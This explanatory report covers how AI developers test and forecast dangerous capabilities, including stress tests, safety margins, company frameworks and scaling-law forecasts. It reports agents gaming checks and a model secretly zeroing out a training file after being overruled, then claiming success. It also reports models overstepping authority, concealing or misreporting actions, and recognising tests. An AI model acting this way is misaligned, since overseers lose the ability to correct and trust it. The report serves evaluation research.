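Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can train away its refusals and teach it new skills. In August 2025, before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI did this itself to see how dangerous the result would be. Wallace and colleagues describe the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They used reinforcement learning to train the model on tasks related to creating biological threats, and gave it a web browser. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag tasks.

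Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had rated below its High threshold in both fields. gpt-oss was perhaps slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but not a substantial advance. Both findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

Comparing the model with o3 helps assess how dangerous it is, and comparing it with other open models helps assess how much danger its release adds. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) likewise lets the company consider what other public models can already do. But if every developer releases a model only slightly more dangerous than the best one available, each can truthfully say that it has added little, even though the total danger keeps growing.

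Like other elicitation, worst-case training sets an upper limit on what attackers could do with the model only if they have no more skill, data or tools than the developer. But it comes closer to a real attack than testing the released model with its refusals in place. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers may keep "low-refusal" versions of their models for testing, and sometimes train them further in the capability of concern. Such a version is more dangerous than the product, so the developer has to guard it more closely.

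### Scenarios that tempt an agent

A test of propensity has to give the model an opportunity to misbehave. Researchers therefore put an agent in a simulated job where it could cheat, exceed its instructions or hide something, and watch what it does.

Gray Swan's tracker includes a test of this kind, with 25 scenarios in which an agent can pass a check without doing the work. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of cases, while Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%. The highest rates were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan wants rates very close to zero because agents have many opportunities to cheat each day. An agent that cheats at 0.8% of its opportunities has about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities.

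Gray Swan gives every model the same scenarios, so this stress test is also a benchmark, and its rates can be compared across models. But 25 scenarios cover few of the ways an agent could cheat, and a model may recognise them as tests. GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the lowest rate, also showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for failures by repeatedly revising their scenarios. They invented a workplace, had an AI agent called Petri simulate the people and tools in it, and read the transcripts before each revision. Once they found a serious failure, they ran that scenario 20 times with each of 12 models, and GPT-5.5 sorted the results into categories.

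In one scenario, the model works as a research agent on a project to remove certain concepts from another AI model during training. It has objected that this will stop the other model from reporting on its own states, but the project leader has overruled it and restricted its right to post. In the main example, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that cancelling the job would alert the team, so it replaced the file that controlled the removal with one full of zeros. The training ran normally but changed nothing. Gemini reported success and admitted what it had done only when the project leader asked directly about unreported changes.

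Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of its 20 runs, 11 of them secretly. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never did. Open interference was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, blocked or altered the work without permission in 13 runs but told the team each time.

In a second scenario, the same model failed in opposite ways. GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a company founder who had paid himself $35,000 and was hiding it from his investors. In one run, it sent the investors a misleading notice and deleted the record of the payment, though it later refused to falsify the minutes of a board meeting. In another, it discovered the fraud and secretly passed information to a lawyer, then warned the investors after the founder had told it to stop. The second run would have passed a test that checked only whether the model obeyed a dishonest user.

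These examples are better evidence that a behaviour exists than of how often it occurs. If a model secretly interferes in 11 of 20 runs, the true rate could be from about 34% to 74%, and if it never does, the true rate could still be up to about 14%. Lynch and colleagues also warn against ranking the models. They developed the sabotage scenario mainly with Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so another model's rate may be low only because nobody had looked for a version of the scenario that would lead it to interfere. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs, more than any other model, but it secretly interfered about as often when it didn't mention this.

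### Ruling out a danger

When a stress test finds nothing, its value depends on how likely it was to find the danger if there was one. Suppose that testers see a 20% chance that a model can carry out a certain attack, and the model then fails their test. If a capable model would fail this test only 5% of the time, and an incapable one always would, the chance that the model is capable falls to

(0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 1.2%

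If poor tools or a small token budget would make a capable model fail a test 60% of the time, the chance that a model has the dangerous capability falls only to 13% after it fails. The same result would come close to ruling out the capability only if a capable model would rarely fail the test.

Testers can estimate how often their methods miss an ability by testing those methods on models with deliberately hidden abilities, as in the experiments with password-locked models. In biology, developers may also compare novices who use the model with experts. If the novices still perform far below the experts on an essential step, the Frontier Model Forum accepts this as evidence that the step remains an obstacle. This reasoning assumes that people well below expert level could not do serious harm.

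A developer also has to decide what to do when it can neither demonstrate a danger nor rule it out. When that happened with Astra in August 2026, OpenAI restricted its own work with the model and started monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including during training and tests. Waiting for proof would have left the model less closely guarded for the weeks needed to get that proof.

### How large a safety margin has to be

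A safety margin is the gap a developer keeps between a measured capability and the level it considers dangerous. It has to leave room for measurement errors and for any gains before the next test.

Suppose a company considers a score of 70% on a certain benchmark dangerous, and its model solves 50 of the 100 tasks. The margin is 20 points. With so few tasks, chance alone could make the score wrong by about

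1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) ≈ 0.10

or 10 points, at the usual 95% level. The company plans to test again in six months and expects better tools and further training to add two points a month until then, or 12 points in all. Together, the error and the expected gains come to 22 points, which is more than the margin. The model could reach the dangerous level before anyone tests it again.

The company could reduce the total to 18 points by testing again after four months. Using 400 tasks instead of 100 would halve the error and reduce the total to 17. But if better elicitation would have raised the original score by five points, even the larger test would leave the company two points short. The estimate of two points a month is only a forecast, and a new training method could add ten points at once.

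Google DeepMind builds a margin like this into its rules. It defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without protective measures, and sets "alert thresholds" below them. An alert is meant to show that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. In the example, the company would set the alert threshold at 70 − 22 = 48%, and the model would already have triggered it. If progress speeds up, Google DeepMind may test more often or change the thresholds.

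The company may also reset an alert that a model has triggered if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. This makes sense when a test proves too easy, but it also lets the company move the alert threshold under commercial pressure. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little accountability to outsiders.

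### What the companies' rules require

| Company | When it tests or reviews again | What a crossed threshold triggers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Before a model moves into internal use, and again before release | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, safeguards during development as well |
| Anthropic | For its periodic Risk Reports | The protections it has planned for that threshold, and an account of the remaining risk |
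| Google DeepMind | Before a new frontier model's first release; for later versions, if they have improved enough | Security for the weights and, before release, protections against misuse supported by a safety case |

Google DeepMind checks a model again after each round of further training. It repeats the full assessment only if the model has meaningfully improved and the improvement could undermine the original reasons for accepting the risk. This saves work on minor updates, but the lighter check must be sensitive enough to detect a gain in a single dangerous skill.

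According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has also committed under European Union rules to consider at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It must revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration increases the risk. The six-month check helps with models OpenAI no longer changes, because outsiders keep finding new ways to use them.

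Anthropic's Risk Reports cover its models' capabilities, the threats they could pose and the protections in place. When the company introduced these reports in February 2026, it planned to publish one every three to six months. It no longer promises to keep risk below a fixed level regardless of what its competitors do. For each threshold, its policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it says it cannot commit to alone. It argues that if careful companies paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development. An obvious objection is that every company can use this argument to justify not stopping.

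Some of Anthropic's thresholds are quite precise. A model crosses the threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the rate of progress. The company admits that it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so much depends on how it argues each case.

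None of the three companies automatically bans the release of a model that crosses a threshold. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement, and it also meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI added safeguards and planned to offer a version that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests only to a smaller, separately approved group.

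### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, because of how the model had behaved in stress tests. It had intended to build the model into ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. The model also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking with the user.

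A Wall Street Journal account, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, adds that the model did worse on these points than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. It sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. In NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, says the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence at completing tasks against its unauthorised behaviour.

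The comparison with GPT-6 Astra makes this reasonably good evidence, since comparisons between models carry over to real use better than rates do. If a model behaved well because it recognised the tests, the problem would not have shown up, so test recognition is more reason to doubt a good result than a bad one.

OpenAI probably lost less by shelving the model than it would have by stopping a major new generation. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and the company hoped to train the same underlying model further and use it in later releases. The decision is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if a delay meant losing its position to a competitor. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gives the company credit but argues that a private business should not be responsible for deciding whether to release its own potentially dangerous product to the public.

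### Models kept for internal use

A model that a company never releases can still do harm. Employees may give it access to valuable code, large amounts of computing power and the training of later models. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview widely for coding, generating data and other work before any customer had it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) considers how such a model could undermine the company from inside, for example by altering the results of safety research or poisoning the data that trains its successor.

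Anthropic did not argue that Mythos Preview was unable to do these things, since the model had the opportunity for most of them. It divided the risk into two parts:

chance of harm = (chance that the model tries) × (chance that it succeeds if it tries)

Experience with earlier models and tests of the model's behaviour inform the first part, and tests of monitoring and security inform the second. Anthropic concluded that the overall risk was very low but higher than for previous models. It gave its experience with earlier models less weight than before because Mythos Preview was a larger step forward. It also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not consider them a significant danger with this model, but said the same standard of care would not be enough for more capable ones.

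A company has reasons to test internal models less, since the users are employees it knows and can monitor, and it can switch the model off at once. Google DeepMind accordingly requires protections against misuse before external release but not before internal use. But for models that could automate AI research, it requires protections before "high-risk" internal use.

Rules about internal use can be hard to interpret. A 2025 commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, concluded that a High rating for cybersecurity "probably" obliged OpenAI to have safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. After the company's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, some experts questioned whether it had properly implemented those safeguards for GPT-5.6, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026).

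OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable. Until summer 2026, the company did not monitor all training and other runs in which models used tools. It now monitors all such training and testing for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models.

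Internal models therefore mainly need different tests, rather than fewer. Temptation scenarios and sabotage tests should come before staff rely on a model, while trials with novices can wait until the developer plans a public release. It is less clear when to test for misuse by a malicious employee. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry guard against insider misuse of AI that can automate research, including misuse by a company's chief executive.

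### Time and access for outside testers

Outside testers can find problems that a developer has missed or would prefer not to find, but they depend on the developer for access to the model. Their strongest complaint is that they get too little time with it. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra, while the Frontier Model Forum estimates that a close look can take a couple of weeks.

Outsiders also have limited access to the evidence. GovAI welcomes Anthropic's Risk Reports but notes that they rely largely on what the company says about itself. An outsider who sees only the finished model can't check what happened during training or whether the company tried a test several times before publishing a good result. The Frontier Model Forum says some developers write down their methods and scoring rules before testing, which makes selective reporting harder, though testers often discover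 flaws in a new test only while running it.

Developers are giving outside reviewers more access. At least four outside groups tested GPT-6.2 Astra for its launch documents. METR and three other organisations now work with OpenAI's internal models and training data. Anthropic shows some reviewers the passages it removes from public reports and asks whether the removals are justified. Anthropic says its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, has been able to request an outside review since April 2026.

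More access also creates risks. Every additional copy of a model or account with reduced safeguards can be stolen or misused, and an outside group may have a weaker sandbox than the developer. OpenAI planned to send outside testers recommended security controls before they ran high-risk tests on Astra. Testers can instead work on the developer's systems, but then they depend on the developer for their tools and records.

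These risks are a better reason to restrict where testers work than to give them only a few days. Developers sometimes let a small group of trusted customers use a model while testing continues, which could give outside testers more time without delaying access for everyone. The Frontier Model Forum considers such limited releases low-risk mainly when the concern is misuse by people with few resources. Limited releases offer much less protection against an agent that might attack other computers on its own.

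## Predicting a model's abilities from smaller models and training data

The developer in the safety-margin example had to guess how fast its model's score would rise. It can make a better estimate for a model it hasn't trained yet, because developers usually train a series of small models before a large one. If the developer can use the small models' results to predict what the large one will be able to do, it can tighten security before starting the expensive training run.

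The usual forecast first estimates a model's prediction error from computing power, then uses that error to estimate the model's score on a task. According to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), Llama 3's developers forecast its scores on multiple-choice tests this way.

### From computing power to loss

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −log(the probability it gave to the token that actually came next), so better predictions mean a lower loss. A scaling law is a formula fitted to the losses of several trained models:

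*L*(*C*) = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−*α*)

- *C* is the training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training.
- *L*(*C*) is the loss after training with that much compute.
- *E* is the irreducible loss, which would remain with unlimited compute because text is partly unpredictable.
- *A* sets the size of the part that compute can remove.
- *α* sets how fast that part shrinks. If *α* is 0.15, a hundred times as much compute halves it, since 100^(−0.15) ≈ 0.5.

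The formula assumes that the developer divides compute well between a bigger model and more data, and researchers at first disagreed about how to do that. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the model should grow much faster than the data, so developers trained early models on too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that both should grow at the same rate. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) traces such disagreements to choices that mostly affect small models, above all how well researchers tune training settings such as the learning rate.

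In one experiment, researchers fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and tested them on a model of 268 million. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they found no usable law. With 64 combinations the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models need more tuning because fewer settings suit them. About 8% of the combinations came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. If a developer tunes its small models badly, their losses will be higher than they should be, and loss can seem to fall faster with model size than it does.

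Even with good tuning, small runs say little about *E*. Take two invented laws, with compute in units of the smallest run:

*L*(*C*) = 1.5 + 2.0 × *C*^(−0.10)  and  *L*(*C*) = 1.8 + 1.7 × *C*^(−0.128)

For runs of 1 to 1,000 units, the two laws never differ by more than 0.03 in loss, which ordinary noise could hide. At 10 million units, the first gives a loss of 1.90 and the second 2.02. Lourie and colleagues saw the same thing with real models when they fitted several laws to separate samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes. The laws agreed near the data but gave widely varying values of *E*.

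### From loss to a task score

The second step fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of models whose loss is known:

score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*r* × (*L* − *L*₀)))

Here *L*₀ is the loss at which a model gets half the tasks right, and *r* sets how steep the curve is. With *L*₀ = 1.95 and *r* = 20, the first law above predicts a score of 73% and the second 21%. The predicted losses differ by 0.12, but the predicted scores differ by 52 percentage points. The largest of the small runs has a loss of 2.50, for which the same curve gives a score of about 0.002%. The small models would all score zero, so the developer could not have fitted the curve to their scores.

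Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) ran into both problems in *Hinted Scaling Laws* when they tried the method on Delphi, a series of openly available models trained in the same way with different amounts of compute. They wanted to predict the largest model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When they fitted both steps to the small models, the forecast was a flat line near zero, off by 16 to 24 points. They then fitted the second step to stronger models from other developers. That fixed the curve, but small errors in the predicted loss still caused large errors in the predicted score, because the largest Delphi model lies near the steepest part of the curve. A company training the world's most capable model would have no stronger models to use for the second step.

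The link between loss and ability also depends on the training data. Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that models with the same loss have the same abilities as long as the data stays the same. A developer that adds more code or biology papers therefore has to refit the second step. Lourie and colleagues also cite a 2025 finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably.

### GPT-4's forecasts in 2023

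OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early public attempt to forecast a leading model's performance. OpenAI fitted a law of the form above to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any partial results, the company used this law to predict the model's final loss on OpenAI's internal code very accurately.

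It also forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. This forecast skipped the loss and went directly from compute to the pass rate, the share of attempts that solve a problem:

−(average of log(pass rate)) = *B* × *C*^(−*k*)

with *B* and *k* fitted to the small models. OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and registered its predictions before training ended. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and four others were almost as good. On the easiest group, GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

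A wrong forecast on easy problems matters little for safety, but OpenAI also left out the 15 hardest problems. The method works only on problems that every small model solves at least once in many attempts, so it could not forecast a dangerous ability that no small model has yet shown. Trends can also reverse. Accuracy on Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge a decision without being misled by its outcome, had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 did much better than its predecessors. OpenAI had not registered a forecast for that task, but extending the old trend would have given the wrong direction.

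### Whether abilities appear suddenly

In 2022, Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models" (quoted in *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models*, 2026). Forecasts based on smaller models cannot predict these abilities, because performance stays close to random guessing up to some scale and then rises well above it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning and some specialised coding tasks among the examples.

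Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the scoring often creates the jump. Suppose a task has ten steps, the model succeeds at each step independently with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the task. The model then completes the task with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Success per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 98% | 82% |

Between the first row and the last, scores would rise by 18 points on a test that gives credit for each step and by 71 on an all-or-nothing test. A model that succeeds at each step half the time completes the whole task about once in a thousand attempts, so it would probably score zero on a test with 100 attempts. Someone who saw only the all-or-nothing scores would think the ability had appeared suddenly.

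Using logarithms, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, helps for the same reason. The logarithm of *p*¹⁰ is 10 × log *p*, so it changes as smoothly as *p*, the success rate per step. The tester still has to run enough attempts to see some successes.

The reply makes some jumps easier to predict, but it does not make them less dangerous. An exploit that needs ten steps fails if only nine work. A developer worried about such a task should measure success on individual steps to forecast the jump, and success on the whole task to judge the risk. The calculation also assumes that the model can't go back and fix a mistake, though agents often can.

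Some jumps remain even when the scoring is smooth. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) repeated the comparison on MMLU and C-Eval, two multiple-choice tests of knowledge, using measures that give partial credit, such as the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. Performance still stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain level, then improved. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves allowed that some real discontinuities could exist, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025).

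Chance also affects when a model acquires such an ability. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that the timing varies randomly, both between models of the same size that start from different random numbers and over the course of training. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes results that fall into two clusters, with some runs having the ability and others lacking it. If three of ten such runs score 60% and the rest score zero, the average is 18%, although no run scored near that. A curve through the averages is therefore misleading, and a forecast for one large run should instead give the probability that it will have the ability.

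A model's loss can fall smoothly while abilities appear suddenly if the model learns thousands of small skills abruptly but at different times, since each skill lowers the average loss only slightly. This explanation, which *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* attributes to earlier work, does not predict when a particular skill will appear. The paper also reports that altering the activity of a few attention heads brought out abilities in models that did not yet show them. A developer might therefore get early warning of an ability by finding its parts before it appears in a test.

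### Forecasts before the large run

If small models score zero, one remedy is to make the test easier by a known amount. Van Adrichem and colleagues give the models hints. In one version, the model sees the first part of a correct solution. In another, it sees the whole solution with some of the words hidden. A third version chooses each word by combining the small model's predictions with those of a stronger model that has the solution in front of it. The researchers then fit a single curve to compute and hints together. Leaving out its adjustable floor and ceiling, it is

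score = *σ*(*β*₁ × log *C* + *β*₂ × *H* + *β*₃)

where *σ* is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, *H* is the size of the hint and the three *β*s are fitted constants. The ratio of *β*₁ to *β*₂ works like an exchange rate. If a certain hint helps as much as ten times the compute, a small model's score with that hint shows roughly what a model with ten times the compute would do without it. To forecast the large model's score on the original test, the researchers enter its compute and set *H* to zero.

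The third version used Delphi models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations to predict the GSM8K score of a model trained with 10²³. Its prediction was within 3 points of the actual score, 25.9%. An ordinary curve fitted to the same small models' unaided scores was 13 points too low, and adding models trained with up to 10²² operations only reduced the error to 12 points. Hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3 across several model families and three mathematics and knowledge benchmarks. In the most extreme case, an ordinary curve fitted to two small Qwen2.5 models predicted almost 100% for a larger one that scored 12%, while the forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

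On Delphi, the forecasts' average error was 3.3 points when the researchers trained most models three times from different random starts, and 10.2 points when they trained each model only once. The method also needs a correct solution to every problem, which will be hard to get for tasks that no model or expert can yet do. Van Adrichem and colleagues have not tried it on dangerous capabilities, but they suggest that a hint could replay part of an agent's successful run. A developer could therefore try the method on hacking by letting a small model start from halfway through a successful attack.

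A developer without its own series of small models can use public models instead. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used the benchmark scores of public models to place each model on an underlying scale of ability, according to the summary in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026). Such a scale can link compute to tasks that few models have attempted. But the method needs many models that already score above zero on related tests, and it gives little guidance about a new design that resembles none of them.

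All these forecasts describe the model as it comes out of the training run, but further training can raise its scores considerably. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore estimate the best score developers can reach after further training, given the compute used to train the original model. They collected results for about 7,000 models, and for each benchmark they fitted a curve that 98% of the models should score below. They fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it on models from the next.

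| Benchmark | Reachable score at 10²⁴ operations | Did the curve hold for later models? |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83% | Less well in the earliest comparison |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 70% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 56% | Yes |
| MATH Level 5 (hard competition mathematics) | 54% | No, later models exceeded it |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 54% | Yes |
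| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42% | Yes |

"Yes" means that the share of later models below the curve was within about two percentage points of 98%. Performance changed fastest in mathematics, where a related estimate of the reachable score for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest models in the data. A developer relying on the early figure would have badly underestimated what people could later do with a model of that size.

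Zhang and colleagues tested their curves only at amounts of compute that earlier models had already used, so the results don't show how well the curves would work for a training run that uses more compute than any before it. The curves are also designed so that one model in fifty lies above them, and that model may be the one that matters when the ability is dangerous.

A developer can also ask a language model to predict a score from a written description of the test. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) collected 2,290 published results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o and described each benchmark without its name or the scores. GPT-5's predictions were off by about 15 points on average, compared with 21 to 23 for always guessing the average score. In a small trial, seven doctoral students were off by 19.6 points.

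This method requires no run, but it estimates how hard a new test is for an existing model, not how a future model will perform. It could help a developer choose which tests to build before a large run. Of the 100 largest errors that Park and colleagues examined, 35 were on tasks where it was unclear what score random guessing would earn. In 32 of the 100, the forecasting model underestimated how mistakes build up over several steps, as in the ten-step task.

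### Forecasts that need a trained or partly trained model

Testers can measure how closely even an unfinished model's predictions follow an expert's solution. A model that can't solve a problem may still recognise the right next step when given the earlier ones. Patel and colleagues gave 18 reasoning models solutions that three strong models had written to problems from six difficult benchmarks. At each token, they recorded measures such as whether the solution's next token was among the model's five most likely choices and how uncertain the model was. They turned 80 such measures into a formula for ranking the models, then tested it on benchmarks they had not used to build it.

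The average correlation between the predicted and true rankings was 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Ranking the same models by their loss on ordinary web text gave 0.36, so loss on general text is a poor guide to reasoning ability when models come from different developers with different data. But a ranking gives only the models' order. It can show that one model is probably better at hard science than another, but not whether either is good enough to be dangerous.

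The same measures can forecast a score during training. Patel and colleagues used them on the first 80,000 steps of one model's training to predict its scores on ten easier benchmarks at 1.4 million steps. The typical error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from loss and 5.5 for one from compute, though the new measures gave the best forecast on only five of the ten benchmarks. In a separate experiment, they used tiny models to choose between sets of training data, which a developer could do before the main run. They picked the better of two data sets more than 85% of the time, using about a hundred-thousandth of the larger model's compute.

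*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes another method that works only during training. A small neural network takes the main model's loss on individual tokens and its past benchmark scores, then predicts a range for later scores. The token losses contain information that the ordinary second step discards, because two models with the same average loss can be good at predicting different tokens.

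General-purpose language models can read training records too. In November 2026, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, gave 11 of them the first 20% of 682 real training runs, with the settings and usually a description and some code, and asked them to predict the rest. The researchers compared each forecast with simply repeating the last value:

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast) / (error of repeating the last value)

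A forecast with a skill of 0.7 has about 30% as much error as repeating the last value would, and a forecast with negative skill has more.

| What was forecast | Best language model | Best curve-fitting program |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in initial training | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Loss in fine-tuning | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Mostly rewards, in reinforcement learning | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Mixed runs by the public, with sparse records | 0.31 | 0.07 |
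| Progress of a single AI research agent | −0.05 | −0.08 |

The best language models made better forecasts than repeating the last value on every kind of training run. On smooth loss curves, they were only slightly better than a program that knew nothing about the experiment. Their knowledge of training helped more when the early part of the curve was uninformative. In one experiment, the researchers trained pairs of models that differed only in a code change, which took effect after the part of the curve the forecasters saw. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 read a description of the change and correctly picked the run with the lower final loss in all 36 pairs.

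Showing GPT-5.6 Sol the complete curves of the three most similar earlier runs also helped, reducing its error by 39%, so a developer with good records of its own runs could probably forecast better than an outsider. No forecaster could reliably predict which runs would fail. Most of these forecasts are of loss or reward, so a developer who wants to know about a model's hacking or biology abilities still has to predict task scores from those measures, which is uncertain.

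The last row of the table covers a different kind of curve, the best result an AI research agent has found so far. This curve often stays flat for a long time and then jumps, and the language models predicted gains that didn't happen. They became useful again when they could see several runs of each task, and their ranking of the tasks by remaining progress had a correlation of about 0.7 with the true ranking. But for a single run, none of the forecasters did better than repeating the last value. So a tester who stops a long run early because it seems to have stalled can't rely on a forecast of what the agent would have done next.

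## Extrapolating trends, and the record of expert forecasts

Forecasts from small models need training records that usually only the developer has. Outsiders can instead measure released models and extend the trend. Benchmark scores can't go above 100%, so outsiders need a scale with no upper limit. Many forecasters use METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time.

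### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to complete the tasks as fast as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a task's length is usually the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people succeed in 40 and 90 minutes, the length is √(40 × 90) = 60 minutes. The professionals have never seen the project before, so they take about as long as a new freelancer would, and longer than an employee who knows the code.

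METR then runs the agent six times on every task and fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

chance of success on a task of length *t* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*b* × (log₂ *H* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *H* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *H*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%. The same curve gives an 80% horizon, which is always shorter. GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes.

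The horizon measures how hard a task is. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. The horizon also averages over very uneven results. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Finally, METR plots the horizons of the best models against their release dates and fits a straight line to the logarithms:

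log₂ *H* = *a* + (months since the first release) / *D*

*D* is the doubling time, the number of months in which the horizon doubles.

### From one hour to 27

In March 2025 the best public model had a horizon of about one hour, and METR's trend since 2019 showed a doubling roughly every seven months. Extending that trend by 20 months, to November 2026, gives

1 hour × 2^(20/7) ≈ 7 hours

That month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. On the face of it, the forecast was too low by a factor of almost four.

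However, the two task sets are not strictly comparable. The new one has much longer and more open-ended tasks, because METR had warned in May that measurements above 16 hours on the older set were unreliable. Changing the tasks can substantially change the same model's horizon. When METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks in January, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and that of an early version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes.

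The November figures also don't fit a single trend from the starting point. Going from one hour to 27 hours takes about 4.8 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. Doubling every 3.6 months since March 2025 would have reached 47 hours.

The starting date for the trend matters even more than the choice of tasks. The table applies the doubling times that METR published in January 2026 to the same starting point of one hour.

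| Period of the trend | Task set | Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | Original | 196 days | 9 hours |
| 2023 onwards | Original | 165 days | 13 hours |
| 2023 onwards | Enlarged | 131 days | 25 hours |
| 2024 onwards | Original | 109 days | 49 hours |
| 2024 onwards | Enlarged | 89 days | 118 hours |

Nobody could have made most of these forecasts in March 2025, because the faster trends are based partly on models released later. A trend over a long period averages over more models but includes years when developers worked differently, while a trend since 2024 is based on only a few models.

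### Cyber tasks and other measures

AISI makes similar estimates for hacking, using the stricter 80% success rate and a fixed token budget that understates what the newest models can do. It put the doubling time at eight months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months by February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

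The horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year if it doubles every eight months, and 5.9-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months. A developer that planned its next tests from the November estimate would have been too slow within three months.

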